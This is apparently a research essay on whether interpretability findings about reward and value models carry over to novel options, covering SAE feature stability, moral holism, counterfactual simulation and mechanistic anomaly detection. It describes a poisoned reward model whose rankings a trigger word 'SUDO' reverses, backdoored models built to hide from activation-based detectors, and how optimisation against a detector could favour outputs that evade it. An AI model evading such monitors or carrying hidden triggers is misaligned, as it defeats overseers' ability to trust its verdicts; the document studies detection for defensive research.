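Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a million. Once you know the bias, the first batch gives you no further information about the second. You could also estimate the bias very accurately from either batch. The bias is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

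When the conditions hold exactly, the main result has a short proof. Let P be one mind's concept, which satisfies mediation, and Q another mind's concept, which satisfies redundancy, so Q = f(X₁) = g(X₂). For any fixed value of P, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can't always be equal unless both are constant. So P determines Q. If P and Q are both natural latents, each determines the other, and the two minds can translate between their concepts. Other versions of the result cover conditions that hold only approximately.

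The theorem assumes that both minds assign the same probabilities to the observations, but this may not hold for novel options. In the care home, let X₁ be what residents report and X₂ be how they live. Satisfaction and wellbeing are equal in every familiar plan, so a single number for both meets the two conditions. The problematic merged feature is therefore a natural latent of the training data. Any two minds that learned only from those plans could agree on it perfectly, even though satisfaction and wellbeing would differ under the bullying plan.

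The hypothesis therefore depends on training data broad enough to include the situations that separate concepts. Language models learn from very broad data. Uselis and colleagues also found that several families of image models arranged their concepts in similar ways, but those image models learned from similar data, so the agreement doesn't show how a mind with different experience would arrange its concepts. Even perfect agreement about concepts wouldn't show how much weight a value model should give them.

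### Signs of instability

Other experiments suggest that features depend on what they are combined with more than a compositional representation would allow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Adding "yellow" to "This is a shovel" should therefore activate extra features without switching off those for the shovel. They tested this on 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and recorded which SAE features were active at the noun.

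Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's features, and adding more adjectives switched off more features. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Wide SAEs had passed a similar test on artificial data, where the experimenters knew the true features, so the method can work in principle.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping features explains losses this large. Absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because SAEs designed to reduce it gave similar results. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, so the model may already have used them before they disappeared.

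The measure weights every active feature equally, so a feature that barely responded to "shovel" counts as much as the strongest one. If most of the lost features were weak, losing them might have little effect on a reward model's verdict. The study gives good reason not to treat an option as a checklist of active features, but it doesn't show how much the verdicts would change.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one SAE feature at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts and compared the directions of the changes. If a feature always had the same kind of effect, the changes would all point the same way. The table shows the results for features that help the model recall which country a city is in.

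| Type of SAE | Features with enough data | Features with one consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

Between 14% and 36% of the features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of the 239 features involved in copying words or following rules from the prompt, only three had one consistent direction. A feature that helps to copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect can vary between prompts even when it does the same job.

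A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, whereas a value model returns one number. A feature could change the scores of thousands of words differently in each context and still raise a reward by the same amount. Hoang and colleagues' test is therefore much stricter than necessary for a value model. Someone could repeat it on a reward model and record only the sign and size of the change in the reward. Their results come from one layer of one model, but they are still a reason not to assume that a clearly labeled feature has a constant effect.

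### A stable concept with an unreliable weight

Most of the evidence for stable features concerns encoding, meaning whether the network represents a concept the same way everywhere. A verdict also depends on the read-out, which turns those features into a score. Suppose a reward model recognises threats in any language or tone, but every threat in its preference data came with swearing. The read-out can fit those data by penalising only the swearing. The model would then give a polite threat a good score, even though it represented the threat correctly.

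A reward model inherits most of its features from its pretrained language model, but its read-out learns from far less data. So the features may well carry over much better than the read-out's weights.

Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments isolate the read-out, because the features in their models are fixed and perfectly compositional. In one task, each option has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature matters. The experimenters left some pairs of features out of the training data. The model got either all the new cases right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly its representation encoded single parts and pairs. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the right answer for two-thirds of the training cases. The models that failed relied on that shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Deep image networks also did worse than chance on this version.

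A perfectly compositional encoding can even prevent the right verdict. If the hidden state is a sum of one vector for each drug, h = u₁ + u₂, a linear read-out gives

w·h = w·u₁ + w·u₂.

Because this score is additive, the model must give the plan with both drugs a 5 and cannot give it −1. To score a bad interaction correctly, the final hidden state must contain a feature that responds to the pair. The smallest training set in Uselis and colleagues' theorem is one starting combination plus one change to each concept. With two concepts, this gives the three familiar cells of the drug table. These can be enough for the model to recognise both drugs in the fourth plan, but they don't determine the plan's value.

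### Should a reason always count the same?

A value model would be easy to predict if each feature added a fixed amount to the score. Moral philosophers have argued about whether good judgment works that way. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan examined a common method for finding out whether a factor matters, which is to describe two cases that differ only in that factor and ask whether one is worse. In James Rachels's pair of cases, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man intends to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him die. The two men's behavior seems equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die is not important in itself.

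Kagan objected that this conclusion follows only if a factor that makes a difference anywhere makes the same difference everywhere. That would be natural if an act's moral status were a sum of separate contributions, but the factors might combine in another way, such as by multiplication. Self-defence is a plausible counterexample. Killing an innocent person may be much worse than letting one die, while someone fighting off a murderer may be equally free to kill the attacker or let him die. If the first difference is 6 points and the second is 0, no fixed penalty for killing can be right in both cases. Researchers make the inference Kagan criticised when they ablate a feature on familiar options and expect the same effect on novel ones.

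People who believe in constant contributions can answer that the example uses the wrong factor. The constant reason might be one against killing someone who has not forfeited protection, which doesn't apply to the attacker. This can be an improvement if the new factor also explains other cases. But adding factors can always restore additivity. In the drug example, a factor for "takes both drugs", worth −6, makes the total additive again, but someone who has seen only the three familiar plans still wouldn't know that factor's weight.

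Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. Under his holism about reasons, a consideration can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I then learn that you stole it from the library. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but not if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red. Dancy allows that a few reasons may always count the same way, and claims only that nothing about reasons requires them to.

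Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Brad Hooker, reply that these examples don't describe the reasons fully. The basic reason to return the book might be that the lender has a right to it, which would count in favour of returning it whenever it was true. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge instead accept that reasons can vary with context, but argue that principles can include the conditions. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" is still a principle, even though borrowing doesn't always count in favour of returning.

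McKeever and Ridge's reply seems to me the most useful for value models because it separates constant weights from a constant rule. A model can follow one rule throughout and still give a feature different weights in different contexts. The theorems about new combinations allow for this if the training data include enough of the interactions. Lippl and Stachenfeld's models could learn which feature mattered in each context because they had seen every feature in both contexts, but they could not have learned an exception that depended on a pair they had never seen.

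It is harder to say how many exceptions there are. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then use them in new cases, so the right acts must share some pattern. Dancy's supporters can reply that people learn by similarity and skill, without a pattern that anyone could write down. A trained value model has a definite rule, since its weights are fixed. But if the holists are correct about good judgment, a model with simple, constant weights would be easy to predict and would often be wrong.

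## Can one check each new option for the familiar mechanism?

Anyone who can describe a novel option to a value model can run the model to get its verdict. The care home model scores the plan with the bullying staff at 0.9, but that number alone doesn't show whether the model reached it the same way it reaches its scores for ordinary plans.

Researchers can therefore take the less ambitious approach of running the model on the new option and repeating their inspection there, rather than predicting its verdict from verdicts on familiar options. To make that prediction, they had to assume that the features keep their effects and that nothing else contributes, but they can test both assumptions on a single described option.

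### Copying a variable into familiar runs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, to predict which of a model's answers to altered questions would be correct.

In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research found that a language model does this with two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is yes if both are true.

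To find where the network stores a variable, Huang and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It runs the model on a base question and a source question, then replaces part of the base question's hidden state with the same part of the source question's:

h_new = (I − QᵀQ)·h_base + QᵀQ·h_source.

Q is a set of perpendicular directions. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along them, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The search adjusts Q until the model's answers after the swap match the two-variable account's predictions. Suppose the base item costs $12 and the limits are $3 and $8, so the right answer is no. If the source item is below its own upper limit, copying the upper-limit variable from the source to the base should change the answer to yes. For each task, the search used 10,000 pairs of familiar questions that the model had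 answered correctly.

Counterfactual simulation applies the same swap to a new question. Suppose the prices are now in pounds and the model answers yes. If it used the familiar mechanism, its upper-limit variable must be true. Copying that variable into dollar questions that fail only on the upper limit should change their answers to yes. Huang and colleagues repeated the swap with many dollar questions. The more often the swap gave the expected answer, the more likely they thought it was that the model had answered the new question correctly. They didn't need the right answer to the new question or any examples of the model's mistakes.

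Changing the currency sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table shows the AUC of several methods for distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each.

| Method | Dollar sign | Changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier on the last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier on the two variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
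| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The classifiers learned from right and wrong answers to dollar questions. They did better than counterfactual simulation on further dollar questions but much worse after the change. Even the classifier that used the hidden states where the variables are fell to 0.693, so finding the variables wasn't enough. Counterfactual simulation probably did better after the change because its swap tests what the rest of the network does with a variable, while a classifier learns only what hidden states tend to look like when the model is right.

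The other four tasks were picking the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each of the five tasks had two altered versions, with changes such as typos, another language or a distracting extra answer. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered versions, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

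The AUC for counterfactual simulation also fell less than the AUC for the model's confidence when the model became less accurate. In one version of the city task, the examples in the prompt all came from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the AUC was 0.903 for confidence and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.693, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation was 0.931.

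### Why a value model is harder to check

These results are good evidence that a mechanism found on familiar inputs can help predict errors on altered ones. But Huang and colleagues chose alterations that did not change the task. Comparing prices works the same way in pounds as in dollars, so the model's answer was right if it still used its old mechanism.

Nothing guarantees that a value model's familiar mechanism will give good verdicts on new options. The care home model scores the bullying plan with 0.9·s + 0.1·w, as it does every other plan, so a check for that mechanism would pass the plan even though its score is far too high. The check can also flag a good verdict. If a model had learned that two drugs are dangerous together, its score for the combination would break the additive rule that fits all its familiar verdicts.

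The method was also weaker where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law. These subjects share little except the format, so researchers knew how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 of the model's own confidence. Researchers' understanding of reward models is usually just as incomplete.

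Some variables in early layers passed the intervention test but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A check on a value model would therefore also have to cover the later steps, including how the features combine into a score.

The check also depends on what researchers compare the result of the swap with. In its simplest form, counterfactual simulation compares it with the model's own output on the new input. Take the earlier model that scores replies by their length x but has a unit, idle in training, that lowers the score once x exceeds 3, and suppose researchers know where the model stores x. Copying x = 5 from a long reply into a run on a short one gives a score of −5, which is also the long reply's own score because the unit responds to x in both runs. Researchers making the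 simple comparison would therefore see nothing unusual. They would notice the unit only by comparing the result with 5, the score that their rule r = x predicts. For tasks with several variables, Huang and colleagues did derive the expected answer from their account of the mechanism.

### Detecting reversed preferences

One can also look for unusual patterns of features, which is easier because it doesn't require explaining the mechanism. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this approach to four reward models, one of them deliberately poisoned.

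The experimenters took pairs of replies that a reward model ranked correctly and altered the replies or the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect which reply is better. In one test, GPT-4o reworded each reply at the five places where the score was most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds, until the ranking reversed. This succeeded for 31% to 53% of the pairs from Anthropic's dataset, depending on the model. In another test, they added a warning to the better reply and an endorsement to the worse one. They also inserted a trigger word, "SUDO", into the prompt for the poisoned model, which reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

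They then trained a small classifier to tell the reversed pairs from the original ones, using the difference between the two replies' average SAE activations in layer 12. For GPT-4o's paraphrases, it was right 92% to 95% of the time across the four models. With the hidden states as input instead, it was right only 51% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

A harder test used changes that were absent from the classifier's training data. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for one of the models, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters.

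| Change to the replies | Hidden states | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases, as in training | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| New added phrases | 54.9% | 83.1% |

With a new rewriter, the error rate rose from about 5% to 27.5%. Some of this increase seems to come from the classifier's learned threshold, which no longer separated the reversed pairs from the originals well. The classifier still generally scored the reversed pairs higher, with an AUC of 0.975 on the new phrases. Resetting the threshold would require some examples of the new change.

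The comparison may also be confounded, because all the reversed pairs had been rewritten and the other pairs had not. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting rewriting instead of reversal. Testing it on rewritten pairs whose ranking stayed the same would help settle this.

Finding a reversal was much easier than correcting it. The most successful correction method learned to adjust the Skywork model's scores using the model's SAE features. It restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs.

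### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also learn from familiar inputs alone, so that it doesn't need examples of what might go wrong. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built one for image classifiers. They trained SAEs on several layers and recorded the average SAE activations, μ, for each class of familiar image. When the classifier labels a new image as a dog, the detector compares the image's activations z with the average for dogs:

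similarity = z·μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖).

It averages this over the layers and flags the image if the average is too low. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector for a transformer-based classifier missed an average of 26.4% of unfamiliar images across eight datasets, compared with 33.9% for the best earlier method. The detector's miss rate ranged from 3.5% for handwritten digits to 83.8% for the hardest set. On a second type of classifier, it missed 30.5%, while one of the older methods missed slightly fewer.

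Such a detector would also raise false alarms. Suppose one option in a hundred is novel. Of 10,000 options, the detector would flag about 74 of the 100 novel ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 13% of the flagged options would be novel.

Karmacharya and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to label the SAE features and to judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often than familiar ones, especially in the later layers. So feature labels become less reliable on new inputs, at least in these classifiers and as judged by a language model.

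However, one can't reliably tell from an option's familiarity whether a model evaluates it in the usual way. An estate agent may value a large city flat in the usual way even though it is unlike anything in the agent's records. A conversation with the trigger word in its prompt looks almost entirely ordinary, but the poisoned reward model evaluates it in a completely different way.

### Does the old explanation cover the new case?

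Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to check new cases for the familiar mechanism. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in November 2022, introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. A robber might later swap it for a fake, and the model would correctly predict that the cameras will still show a diamond. Christiano proposes finding the explanation for this prediction in the training cases and then testing whether the same explanation covers the new one.

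In general terms, f is a number that the model produces, such as a value model's score, and E[f] is its average over the training data. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training. For the model that scores replies by length, suppose the training lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 3, so that the average score is 1.5. A reply with x = 5 scores −5, which is 6.5 below the average. The familiar mechanism accounts for a rise of 3.5 and the idle unit for a fall of 10. Most of the verdict therefore has a new cause, even though the reply is an ordinary text that happens to be long.

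The calculation is easy here because the formula is known. For large networks, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022 and was trying to develop one. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible by any plan.

Researchers have meanwhile tried statistical substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 others. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among hard questions, all with names that were new to the detectors.

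This test suits the purpose well because both types of test question were unfamiliar, so a detector that flagged everything new would have scored no better than chance. One of the better detectors, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, had an average AUC of 0.936 on the Mistral model and 0.791 on the Llama model. But no detector worked on all the tasks. On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, the average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance.

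Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of input to the detectors, including SAE features and estimates of the effect of ablating each attention head. Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, which suggests that combining them wouldn't help much. The detectors did better on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that used only one name for each way of answering, probably because they could recognise the familiar name.

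### Shaking the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a method that doesn't look at activations. They slightly change all the network's weights many times, and after each change they record how well the network still produces its original output on the new input. They do the same for a small set of trusted inputs. If the new output depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the same changes should damage both, so the two records should be correlated. A low correlation suggests that the new output depends on a different mechanism.

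The changes are larger in directions that hardly affect the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in those directions, because otherwise it would disturb the model's normal behaviour and someone would notice. An idle circuit's weights would lie there too, since the familiar data doesn't constrain them.

They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are planted mechanisms that a trigger sets off. On a standard benchmark of seven attacks on image models, its average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models built to hide their backdoors from detectors that use activations.

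Applied to the care home, this method would disagree with the earlier check. The familiar data fix the sum of the two weights, a + b, but leave their difference free. Suppose the random changes shift the sum by about 0.1 and the difference by about 1, independently of each other. The score of an ordinary plan is (a + b)·w, so it depends only on the sum. The bullying plan's score is a, which is half the sum plus half the difference. Its correlation with the score of any ordinary plan is

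0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.10,

while any two ordinary plans have a correlation of 1. The method would flag the bullying plan, even though the model applies the same formula to all of them.

Both answers are reasonable, because "the same mechanism" can mean that the formula is the same or that the familiar data determined the part of it that decides the verdict. Here the formula is the same, but the familiar data did not determine that part. The second sense seems more useful for judging whether to trust a verdict, since the developers' tests on familiar plans supported only the sum of the weights. Almost every interesting novel option will be anomalous in that sense.

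### What to do with a flagged option

The evidence on ordinary novelty is more limited than the evidence on backdoors, but it supports the same conclusion. Keenan and colleagues report preliminary results in which unfamiliar and adversarially altered images could also be distinguished from normal ones. A detector of unusual inputs should flag such images, but someone who uses a value model mainly to compare new options may find that the detector flags nearly all of them. Raising the threshold would produce fewer flags, but it is not obvious how to choose a threshold without knowing which of the new verdicts are wrong.

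Developers also can't learn from a flag what the verdict should have been. In the preference experiments, a detected reversal implied the right answer because the experimenters had made sure the better reply stayed better. With the semi-sentient teddy bears, the developers would learn only that their model's score rests on something new. Daniel Filan's interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, treats the relation between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the core problems (Filan (2023)). The developers could discard the flagged option, work out its value themselves, or ask people to choose between rival hypotheses, as in the coin game.

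Christiano suggests shutting the system down when a case is flagged and retraining it on that case. He adds that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown would be disastrous, or when nobody can adequately supervise the flagged case. The second condition is common for value models, because people often want a model's verdict on cases where they are unsure of their own.

Missed anomalies matter more when developers pick the best of many options. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 replies and an unusual mechanism has inflated the scores of ten. If a detector misses 26.4% of such cases, and its misses are independent, it would let at least one of the ten through about 95% of the time. If the missed replies' scores are inflated enough, one of them will win. Training a language model against both the reward model and the detector could make this worse, since it would favour replies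 that get past the detector.

Some options can't be checked in time. Just 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations, and counterfactual simulation requires many extra runs for each one. Checking each option when it comes up doesn't help a developer with earlier decisions, such as whether to rely on the model at all, and no one can check a plan before someone has thought of it. For options they can't check in time, people still need a general explanation that they have some reason to trust.

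### Testing explanations by their predictions

The obvious way to justify that trust is to use the explanation to predict verdicts on shifted data before running the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased; if it responds to men, the model may be translating correctly. Both explanations fit all the training data, so the only way to distinguish them is to test their differing predictions on new sentences.

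Lee and colleagues apply these three standards to four families of methods: SAEs, attention maps, simple classifiers on hidden states, and models with built-in concepts. No family meets all three. They rate SAEs as not reproducible and only "maybe" predictive.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* sets a similar standard and illustrates it with a prediction of Darwin's. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a long enough proboscis must exist there. Biologists found it more than four decades later. The paper says most research on networks' mechanisms is still descriptive, and warns that a successful prediction doesn't always show understanding. In the bracket experiments, for example, an attention pattern could predict a model's rule without helping to produce it.

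This standard is practical for value models because researchers can apply it just by running the model, without human judgments. If one researcher thinks the care home model relies mainly on reported satisfaction and another thinks it relies mainly on wellbeing, a single run on the bullying plan would settle the disagreement.

A good record of such predictions supports further predictions only about similar options. If an explanation predicts 95 of 100 rankings correctly, its true success rate on options drawn in the same way is probably between about 89% and 98%. That result is only weak evidence about options that differ from the familiar ones in some other way. Researchers can make the test more demanding by including several kinds of shift in it and fitting the explanation without data from any of them.

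A competition announced in 2026 will apply a test of this type to strong reasoning models (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it correctly. They have to use the model's behaviour and internal workings to predict whether it will still succeed when the organisers alter the problem, for instance by changing its numbers. The organisers can generate as many variants as they like because mathematicians have written the reasoning behind each solution as a short program. Thirty of the problems will stay secret for the final test.

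In early trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier on the hidden states was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Both figures have wide margins of error. The model's confidence was the better predictor, as it was in the multiple-choice task of Huang and colleagues.
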